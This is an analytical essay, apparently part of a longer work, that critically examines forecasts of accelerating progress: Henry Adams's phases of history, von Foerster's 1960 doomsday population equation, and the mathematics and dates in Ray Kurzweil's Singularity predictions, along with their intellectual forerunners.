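Adams's dates depend on his choice to count in years. The square root of 300 years is 17.3 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or 5 years. The table applies his rule to the 300-year Mechanical Phase in four units.

| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
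| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

No genuine law of nature behaves like this. An astronomer who switches from miles to kilometres still predicts the same eclipse.

The series does not converge on an end either. After the phase of about 4 years would come phases of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and later ones would approach one year without falling below it, so their total length has no limit. Adams's series ends in 1921 because he had no phase to put after the Ethereal one, not because of the acceleration.

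Adams could not have derived a timetable from Willard Gibbs's rule, which describes substances in equilibrium and has no variable for time. He took his "law of squares" from gravity and electricity, where a force weakens with the square of the distance, and that relationship implies nothing about how long one period of history lasts compared with the next.

Adams had tried gravity first. He compared human thought to the comet of 1843, which fell toward the sun for centuries, swung round it within hours at about 350 miles a second and flew back the way it had come. The comparison failed on his own evidence, because thought would already have passed its fastest point and the comet sped up far too slowly to match the growth in society's power. He estimated that this power had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, which matches his earlier figure of a doubling every ten years. He concluded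 that thought must be less material than a comet and turned to electricity for a steeper law. But a steady doubling every ten years doesn't require a steeper law, and it would have made society only about four times as powerful in 1921 as in 1900.

The last phase also lost its physical basis. Adams wrote that the ether was as undeniable as a granite rock, but Einstein's theory of relativity, first published in 1905, did not require an ether, and physicists abandoned the idea.

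It is hard to tell how seriously Adams took the dates. He described the exercise as guessing for amusement, left the real values to physicists and told them to try another formula if this one did not fit. His brother wrote that Henry dearly loved paradox but was intensely serious about his philosophy. Because the formula could be replaced so freely, no event could refute the general theory, though the dates could still be wrong. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics within a few years of 1921, which is hard to reconcile with thought having reached its limit. The later date, 2025, rests on the same choice of unit and on an extra century that Adams added for the sake of argument, though it may look prescient to someone who expects a Singularity soon.

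### A population that grows faster as it gets larger

Von Foerster, born in Vienna, worked at the University of Illinois and was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Unlike Adams, he and his students had a series of numbers with a natural unit, people.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual equation for population growth. A population's yearly growth is the number of individuals, N, times a productivity, a, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as the population gets more crowded, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. This produces a logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles quite well.

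People can communicate, however, and therefore form coalitions. In the language of game theory, animals play against one another, while a human population that cooperates closely enough is like a single player whose only opponent is nature. More people may then make a stronger coalition, with better technology and living conditions. The authors therefore let productivity rise with population:

a = a₀ · N^(1/k),

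where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. This is hyperbolic growth, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the year, K is another constant and t₀ is the year in which the population becomes infinite. They called t₀ "doomsday".

To estimate the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded those that seemed to be copies of one another, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

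N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The curve typically deviated from the data by 7%. The exponent is very close to 1, so B in Roodman's notation is almost exactly 1.

The doubling time is then about half the time left until doomsday. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its formula gives 0.50.) In 1960, with 67 years to go, the population should have been doubling about every 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by the end of 2025 it should have been doubling every six months.

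The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the fit gave a range from 2021 to 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Alice Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

### The formula against the actual population

Later writers, among them the Russian anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, use a rounded version of the formula:

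population in millions = 215,000 / (2027 − year).

This gives 215,000/67, or 3,209 million, for 1960; 215,000/37, or 5,811 million, for 1990; and 215,000/7, or 30,714 million, for 2020. The table compares these results, in billions, with those of the original 1960 equation and with the actual population.

| Start of year | Rounded formula | 1960 equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
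| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 215 | 205 | 8.3 |

Both versions are within 10% of the actual world population in 1990, thirty years after the paper appeared. By 2020 they give more than three times the actual figure. In Gibbs's article, the historian Alan MacEachern says the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

The equation's error appeared earlier in the growth rate than in the population total. In the 1960 equation, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday, which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8% in 1990 and 1% in 2020. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the equation required, the population was about 12% above the curve in 1970. Growth then slowed, but the curve didn't catch up until the mid-1990s. For some twenty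 years, the equation therefore gave roughly the right population even though the growth rate was falling instead of rising.

Doubling times show the same pattern. Hart (2026) notes in *News just in* that the population reached 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. If each doubling took half of the remaining time, these three would have taken about 111, 50 and 26 years. They took 121, 48 and 48. The first two are close to the prediction, but the third took almost twice as long.

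### How falling birth rates broke the fit

In 1960 women had five children on average, and there were 32 births a year per thousand people. Hart gives the present figures as 2.2 children and 16 births. Death rates also fell, but not enough to keep growth rising. The equation could not account for this change because it made the growth rate depend only on the size of the population. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for the possibility that people "might choose to have fewer children".

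That is true of the equation but less so of the paper. Its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and says this would require roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by that much. The paper predicted that this would be extraordinarily difficult, though, and the measures it listed were legislation, heavy taxes on large families and the loss of tax deductions. Some governments, above all China's, did use compulsion, but birth rates also fell in many countries without it.

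In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) reports finding a letter in von Foerster's papers that describes the factor missing from the equation. A woman in Nova Scotia wrote it in November 1960 after reading about von Foerster's article. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. She told him that women had no real choice about how many children they bore, and that overpopulation would soon be under control if the law allowed them to choose. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

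Even if family size had not changed, the equation could not have held until 2026. With a birth rate of 32 per thousand and no deaths, the population would have grown by at most 3.2% a year, and the equation requires faster growth than that from about 1996. By 2020 it requires at least 144 births per thousand people, more than twice the highest rates recorded for any country. Much of the acceleration before 1960 came from falling death rates, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improved while births stayed high. This source of acceleration was bound to run out because a death rate cannot fall below zero.

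### Whether the authors meant the date as a forecast

Many readers in 1960 took the paper literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster was predicting the extinction of the human race "with earnest and scholarly equations". As the day approached in 2026, the journal *Science* revisited the article it had published, and the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a conference on end-of-the-world predictions.

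The economist Javier Birchenall wrote the piece in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). According to Luis Rocha in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Birchenall credits the 1960 paper with a new way of modelling population and follows its predictions from early success to final failure. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects that this treats a tongue-in-cheek argument as a forecast. He says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population growth before scarce resources limited it.

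There is good evidence that the joke was intended. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about population again. The archive shows that the authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then changed this to "squeezed" because it was funnier. Von Foerster himself took seriously a joking letter that *Science* was about to print. He wrote a withering reply and had to revise it in a hurry when he learned of his mistake.

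The date is also conditional. According to the subtitle, the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two millennia. But von Foerster and colleagues did predict, "with considerable confidence", that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, so hunger would not stop the growth. They recommended that people regulate the population, and warned that the task was getting harder every minute. They did not predict that the population would regulate itself, although Rocha's summary partly suggests this.

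Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore probably intended a warning. They expected growth to keep speeding up unless societies made an effort to stop it, but they did not expect an infinite number of people. The prediction about food has held up fairly well. The expectation about growth began to fail within a decade, when women in many countries began to have fewer children.

### What a good fit over two thousand years could show

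The paper did show that an exponential cannot describe a population that took more than three centuries to double before 1805 and 48 years to double after 1926. Over most of recorded history, larger populations grew faster, and the equation predicted population well for three decades after publication.

The evidence is weaker than its span of two thousand years suggests. Between the year 1 and 1958 the fitted curve rises by a factor of about 29, which is fewer than five doublings, and the first doubling takes more than half of that time. The early figures are also uncertain. The curve puts the population in the year 1 at about 95 million, while modern estimates compiled by the US Census Bureau range from 170 million to 400 million. The typical deviation of 7% from the curve therefore partly reflects which estimates the paper used.

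They argued that their extrapolation was modest, because doomsday lay only 4% beyond their last observation. By the same reasoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures depend on the curve being correct. The 4% is also a poor measure of how far they extrapolated, because it counts calendar years. Their data covered a 29-fold increase in population, while their equation implies infinitely many doublings in the 67 years from 1960 to doomsday.

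Extending the curve backwards also leads to absurdity. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that the first human being lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that the equation assumes people who can communicate, an assumption that loses its meaning in the distant past. An equation based on cooperation may also stop holding in the future, when people start to use what they know to have fewer children, as Condorcet predicted in 1795.

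A close fit is also weak evidence for any particular cause. Growth would have followed much the same curve if cooperation had raised productivity, as in the paper's explanation, or if death rates had been falling for reasons unrelated to population size. The paper's explanation also has two parts, that more people produce better technology and that better technology produces more people. The second part failed from the 1960s onwards, as people became richer and had smaller families. The first may still be true, and the economist Michael Kremer later built a model of long-run growth on it.

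## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999 to 2024

Von Foerster's equation made growth depend on the number of people, and it failed when people began to have smaller families. Kurzweil's theory does not depend on a growing population. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and later writings, he argued that progress speeds up because people use their best tools to make better ones. His main evidence was the falling price of computing.

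### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Moravec

Kurzweil prints the remark about an "essential singularity" as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's one-sentence summary of a conversation with him, published in the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam gave no rate for the acceleration they had discussed, so Kurzweil goes beyond Ulam's report when he credits von Neumann, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with the idea that progress is exponential.

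In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but he did not try to guess the principles they would use. He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first one in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Kurzweil quotes this passage at the start of a section but ends the quotation just before the condition.

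The hardware argument owes most to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the figure to every two years. Moore's law covers only chips, but in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec extended the trend backwards by plotting the computing power that a dollar bought on earlier machines, including mechanical calculators.

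Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and concluded that the retina does the work of 1 billion computer instructions per second. The brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines, and he expected cheap computers to match the brain in the 2020s.

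This view was unusual when he first held it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's first forecast was far too optimistic about timing. In 1978 he suggested in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that machines might equal people within about a decade. He also wrote that cultural and technological evolution might completely replace the slower kind based on DNA, an idea that became central to Kurzweil's theory.

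### How Vinge's Singularity differs from Kurzweil's

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the Singularity. He listed four ways it might arise: from a computer, from a large network together with its users, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. He thought von Neumann had still been describing normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

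Vinge used the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades only to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Largely on that basis, he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said it might never arrive if engineers failed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, so that its performance levelled off and no machine ever "woke up".

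Kurzweil instead defines the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Under Vinge's definition, a Singularity would arrive if a laboratory built a superhuman machine after thirty years of stagnation, even though Kurzweil's law would have failed. The law could also hold for computing, with power continuing to double, without producing the superhuman mind that Vinge's definition requires.

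In practice, Kurzweil's argument depends on both the trend and the superhuman minds. He accepts that people with unaided brains could not keep up with endlessly accelerating progress, so he expects machines to take over the work. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who would use their abilities to become more intelligent still. Human researchers produced all the growth in his historical data, so the data support his forecast only up to the point where machines replace them. After that, the forecast depends on Good's mechanism.

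The two men also expected the change to happen at different speeds. Vinge thought it might take a month or two, or even a day or two, and that nobody could foresee what would follow. At a lecture in San Francisco, summarised in *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), Kurzweil said he expected a "soft takeoff" and that other believers in the Singularity considered him somewhat conservative. He also thinks people can say something useful about life after the Singularity, because their powers of abstraction are strong enough.

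### Two feedback loops and a series of S-curves

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) is the fullest short statement of the theory. It describes two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods for the next. DNA gave living things a way to record successful designs, so later evolution went faster. Kurzweil thinks technology works the same way. In his Edge talk, he says that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire, but that designers now set some high-level parameters and computers work out twelve levels of detail beneath them.

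In the second loop, people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this investment raises the growth rate itself. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005, Kurzweil writes, its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year.

Kurzweil accepts that any single method follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. In essays he reissued in 2020 as *Celebrating*, he explains that another method is usually ready because investors fund the search for a replacement as progress slows, and the replacement often already has a small market of its own. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors were already in use in portable radios. He calls the overall exponential a "cascade" of S-curves.

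S-curves that follow one another don't have to add up to an exponential, though. Suppose that each new method raises the ceiling tenfold. If a new method arrives every ten years, the long-run trend is exponential. But if the gaps between them are 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, the ceiling after t years is only

(1 + t/10)^3.32.

This has no upper limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Kurzweil therefore needs replacements to keep arriving on time and bringing equally large gains. His argument about investment explains why people would look for a replacement, but one may not be physically possible.

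Critics often compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran out. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two almost unlimited resources, the designs it has already accumulated and a varied environment that keeps providing new options. He agrees that matter and energy set a final limit on computing. In 2001 he did not expect computers to approach that limit in the twenty-first century, but he thought it would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

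In the most general version of the law, "order" grows exponentially. Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose. A longer recording of radiation from space contains more data but no more order, while a simpler scientific theory may contain more order in less data. The distinction is sensible, but he gives no unit for order, just as Teilhard gave none for complexity. The evidence for exponential growth therefore has to come from things people can count, above all from computers.

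### Five ways to build a computer

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. They fall into five paradigms, his word for technical methods:

1. electromechanical machines, such as those that processed punched cards for the 1890 US census;
2. machines built from relays, or electrically operated switches;
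3. vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election victory in 1952;
4. computers built from separate transistors, which guided early space launches;
5. integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

As his example of a relay machine, Kurzweil names "Robinson", which he says broke the German Enigma code. Codebreakers actually used Heath Robinson against a different cipher, and Turing's machine for Enigma was the bombe. This error doesn't affect the trend.

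Kurzweil plotted computing power per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth forms a straight line, and found that the line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially.

The chart is good evidence that the trend began before the chip and continued through four changes of method, but it is weaker evidence for a law of all technology. Kurzweil also cites DNA sequencing, data storage, communications and the size of the internet, but all of these are information technologies or depend on them. The chart does not show that houses, aircraft or medicines improve in the same way.

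### The mathematical model

The 2001 essay includes a small model of how computers help people build better computers. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁ · W.

He then assumes that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

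dW/dt = c₂ · V.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, and therefore W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows exponentially, and so does computing power. The first feedback loop thus produces an ordinary exponential, or B = 0 in Roodman's notation.

This result requires computing power to be exactly proportional to knowledge. If computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, V would rise by the same amount every year instead of growing exponentially. If it grew with knowledge to the power 1.1, both computing power and knowledge would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because improvements to circuits, wiring and processors multiply one another's effects. But he gives no measurement of knowledge that could show whether the true exponent is 0.5, 1 or 1.1.

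To explain the upward bend in his data, he adds spending on computers, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate n:

N = N₀ · e^(nt) and dW/dt = c₂ · N · V.

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N₀ · e^(nt), which itself rises exponentially. With g for the growth rate at the start, the solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(g/n) · (e^(nt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, so it never becomes infinite. The second exponential comes from the assumption about spending, not from better tools alone.

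Kurzweil makes a mistake in solving these equations. The solution he prints has t² in the exponent, so its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially. This does not affect his forecasts, which he takes from a separate formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The fitted formula is a true double exponential, so its doubling time falls, from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The table gives the four dates that Kurzweil derived from it and the dates that follow if growth continues at its rate in 2000.

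| Computing power | Price | Kurzweil's date | Constant growth after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 | 2028 |
| One human brain | 1 cent | 2037 | 2048 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 | 2068 |
| All human brains | 1 cent | 2059 | 2088 |

The second exponential barely changes the first date but brings the last one forward by almost thirty years, so it matters whether growing investment explains that exponential. There are two reasons to doubt that it does.

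The equations do not contain the loop that Kurzweil describes in words. He says that people spend more on computers because computers have improved, but in the model spending depends only on time. If spending instead rose in proportion to V, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W². That is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, and it leads to the finite-time singularity that Kurzweil rejects.

The other doubt is that returns to research, meaning the improvement that a given increase in effort brings, were evidently far lower than the model assumes. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. The fitted formula raises the growth rate 3.4-fold in a century, so spending should also have risen 3.4-fold. But by Kurzweil's account, the field grew from a handful of projects to a trillion-dollar industry in about sixty years. Spending must have grown many thousandfold while the growth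 rate roughly tripled. Spending also cannot repeat such a rise, because by 2005 the industry's revenue was already about a fiftieth of world output.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shift", or overall technical progress, doubles every decade. His best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, comes from this estimate and not from the model above. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, present-day society would seem as remote to people after the Singularity as Ice Age hunters seem to us.

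His arithmetic appears to work decade by decade. By 2010 the rate is twice that of 2000, so he counts the whole decade as 20 years of progress. The next decade counts as 40 years and the last as 10,240:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The figures in his San Francisco lecture also fit this method. He spoke of 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, and the method gives a sum of 10,220 years for nine decades.

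The method overstates the total because it applies the rate at the end of each decade to all ten years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve:

∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 = (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's figure is about 39% too high on his own assumptions. The same error affects his claim that a century of progress would take 25 years from 2000, when it should take 30. His claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth does not depend on the method, because ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024.

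Extending the doubling backwards raises a more serious problem. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the whole twentieth century had achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. His decade-by-decade method gives this figure if the rate doubled every decade from 1900. But then the years from 1900 to 1920 contributed only about 15 days of progress at the 2000 rate. It is hard to believe that the world of 2000 achieved as much in 15 days as people did in those two decades, when they built the first aeroplanes, spread electric power and the car, and worked out relativity.

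Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time was longer in the past, since he also thinks the acceleration is accelerating. The early decades would then count for more, but a shorter doubling time in future would also raise the forecast well above 20,000 years. He gives no unit of progress that would show which version is right, so the 20,000-year figure is best treated as an illustration of the effect of ten doublings.

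### Six epochs of the universe

The law of accelerating returns is also a theory of history. Kurzweil divides the past and future of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored.

| Epoch | Where the information is stored |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
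| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains joined to computers |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout space |

Each epoch uses what the previous one produced, which Kurzweil calls "indirection". DNA-based evolution produced brains, and people with brains and thumbs produced technology. To support his claim that the steps come ever faster, he uses a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", on which the gaps between major events shrink.

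The earliest stages of Kurzweil's history don't fit an accelerating pattern. In his own account, atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, molecules a few million years later, and life only after billions of years more. The acceleration starts with living things because the first feedback loop requires designs that can be inherited and improved, which atoms don't have.

The Singularity begins the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth and reorganises matter so that it computes as efficiently as physics allows. Kurzweil calls this the destiny of the universe, and says its timing depends on whether anyone can get around the speed of light. A trend in computer prices cannot establish that this will happen. The prediction also requires that intelligent beings will want to turn the universe into computers, and that nothing, including another civilisation,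 will stop them.

### Why human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much stricter than those of other versions of the test.

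The hardware half of Kurzweil's forecast starts from an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶. He expected supercomputers to reach this level around 2010 and $1,000 machines by 2020.

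Moravec's estimate was one-hundredth of the rounder figure. Kurzweil points out that even large errors like this move the date only a little. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, or less than seven years if computing power doubles annually. This tolerance for error is a strength of forecasts based on exponential growth, as long as the growth continues and the brain's capacity is the right target.

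Kurzweil's argument about software is weaker than his argument about hardware. He agreed that a fast enough computer would not be intelligent without the right programs, and he expected researchers to get these by reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He thought they would have effective models of all of them by the mid-2020s, leaving a few years to build a machine that could pass the test.

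AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs this reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The group objects that Kurzweil says knowledge of the brain is growing fast but never compares that growth with hardware's or works out how many years it will take to learn enough. The resolution of brain scans can double every year while scientists' understanding of them grows much more slowly. Kurzweil's date of 2029 therefore rests on both a calculation about hardware and a judgement about software.

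### Why the Singularity in 2045

The later date is a threshold that Kurzweil chose. AI Impacts sets out the calculation, which in outline goes as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. Each year's new machines will therefore supply at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
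3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so that each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

Kurzweil decided that the third step, where the machines built each year match humanity, would not yet change human intelligence profoundly enough to count as a Singularity, but that the fourth would. He writes "I set the date" in the questions and answers, and the wording is accurate because nothing in the curve distinguishes a billionfold from a thousandfold or a trillionfold.

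AI Impacts finds the choice of a billionfold hard to justify. If machines add the equivalent of all human thought every year from the early 2030s, it is unclear why the disruption should wait until the 2040s. A billionfold makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. The group also notes that Kurzweil compares brains with the machines built in a single year, when he should count all the machines in use. This error matters less because, if output doubles every year, all earlier machines together equal about one more year's production, so counting them moves the date by roughly a year.

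Kurzweil says that growth rates will still be finite in 2045, and that progress will look like a sudden break only to people whose brains have not been enhanced. But he also writes of a "nearly vertical phase" and of a "knee" in the curve, although exponential curves have no knee. In 2005 he thought the trends were just beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that the curve had begun to steepen sharply in the early 2020s.

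### What changed in *The Singularity Is Nearer*

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates, the six epochs and the expectation that people will merge with AI. He now says explicitly that "singularity" is a metaphor and that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He expects links between the brain and the cloud in the 2030s, and he warns that humanity may not survive if people fail to handle the dangers.

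Kurzweil has narrowed the law. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and to any true evolutionary process. The introduction to his 2024 book states that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. This version fits his evidence better, but it supports the Singularity only if information technology comes to control most of what matters to people, including manufacturing and medicine, which he expects.

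Kurzweil's argument for 2029 has also changed. In 2005 he relied on detailed models of the brain. By 2024 his main examples were GPT-4 and Gemini, language models built by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without copying a scanned brain. He presents such networks as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The resemblance is loose, but his forecast did not depend on building AI from detailed brain models.

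Other forecasts moved closer to Kurzweil's. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus was between the 2040s and 2050s while he was writing early drafts, then reached 2029 in May 2022 and at one point 2026. He also recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought machines that could describe a picture were at least two decades away, but Google presented one the next month.

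The hardware figures moved the other way. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. This is a doubling every 16 months, the same figure he gives elsewhere in the book. In 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year, which would have produced a 262,000-fold gain. His 2001 formula implied a gain of about 220,000-fold, with the doubling time down to 11 months by 2023. Progress was still exponential and very fast, but the second exponential had disappeared. The new book's chart, which begins in 1939, shows what he calls a roughly straight line, whereas in 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upwards.

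A slower doubling time would considerably delay the threshold Kurzweil set for 2045. He projected that the computing power $1,000 buys would grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which takes 30 doublings. Fitting them into about 14 years requires a doubling every five or six months. At one every 16 months, they would take 40 years. Even if $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the early 2030s, as he projected, the threshold would move to the early 2070s. Spending ten times as much on computers would bring it forward by only four or five years.

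This means that Kurzweil's original calculation no longer leads to 2045, although he writes that humanity has kept on schedule. It does not show that human-level AI will be late, since that depends on software and total investment as well as the price of computing.

He has also described the threshold differently over time. In 2005 it was the point at which the machines produced in a year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In a later statement quoted in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, it was a billionfold increase in people's effective intelligence through merging with AI. In 2024 he wrote that people would extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. An exponential curve should reach these thresholds at different dates. A millionfold increase takes ten fewer doublings than a billionfold one, or about 13 fewer years at 16 months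 per doubling.

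## How far Kurzweil continues the older theories, and whether Popper's objection applies to him

Kurzweil says he found the law of accelerating returns by studying computers, but several commentators regard it as the latest in the line of theories that runs from Condorcet and Hegel to Teilhard. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that all such theories fail because nobody can discover a law that governs the whole of history. If the commentators are right, Popper's objection may also apply to Kurzweil.

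### The case for continuity

The philosopher Eric Steinhart gives the longest list of forerunners. Besides Hegel, Peirce, Adams and Teilhard, he includes Samuel Butler, an English writer who argued around 1870 that machines were evolving and would soon be far superior to people. He also includes the rocket engineer George Harry Stine, whose May 1961 essay in the science fiction magazine *Analog* used trend curves to predict that something big would happen early in the twenty-first century. Steinhart thinks Adams was almost certainly the first person to treat history as a self-accelerating technological process. Condorcet had described a self-accelerating process a century earlier, but in his account science and teaching advanced each other.

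Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, finds a counterpart in Teilhard to each of Kurzweil's six epochs. He counts both men as believers in an Omega Point, a godlike final state towards which the universe is evolving. Kurzweil's version is weaker, since he writes that evolution moves "inexorably" towards this ideal without ever quite reaching it. Wiley calls the overlap almost exact and finds six stages in Teilhard: the development of the earth, life, brains, humankind, the noosphere and cosmic consciousness.

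Teilhard's stages match Kurzweil's epochs less closely than this suggests. Steinhart finds only four past stages in Teilhard (stars, planets, life and intelligence) and says that he is dividing Teilhard's history to fit Kurzweil's scheme. He also replaces Teilhard's word "consciousness" with "computation", because he cannot defend the claim that atoms have minds. The fifth stage in Wiley's list starts with the first human thoughts, while Kurzweil's fifth epoch starts when people merge with computers. Steinhart and Wiley drew different lists from Teilhard, so some of the resemblance to Kurzweil comes from how they read Teilhard.

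The historian Michael Bess says in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, that Kurzweil shares with Hegel and Teilhard the belief that the universe develops as an acorn grows into an oak, following a plan it has contained from the start. This is a fair reading, because Kurzweil gives the universe a purpose as well as a direction. In 2005 he wrote that "the purpose of the universe reflects the same purpose as our lives", which is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge.

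In an essay for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Walter Russell Mead applies the word "singularity" to any complete break with the past. He says that mainstream American thinkers have long hoped for a "Liberal Singularity", in which tyranny, poverty and war disappear, and that communists offered a rival route to a total transformation. Nuclear war and runaway climate change would also count as singularities. Mead worries that people who expect either utopia or extinction will stop tolerating political opponents, since the opponents' mistakes could destroy everything.

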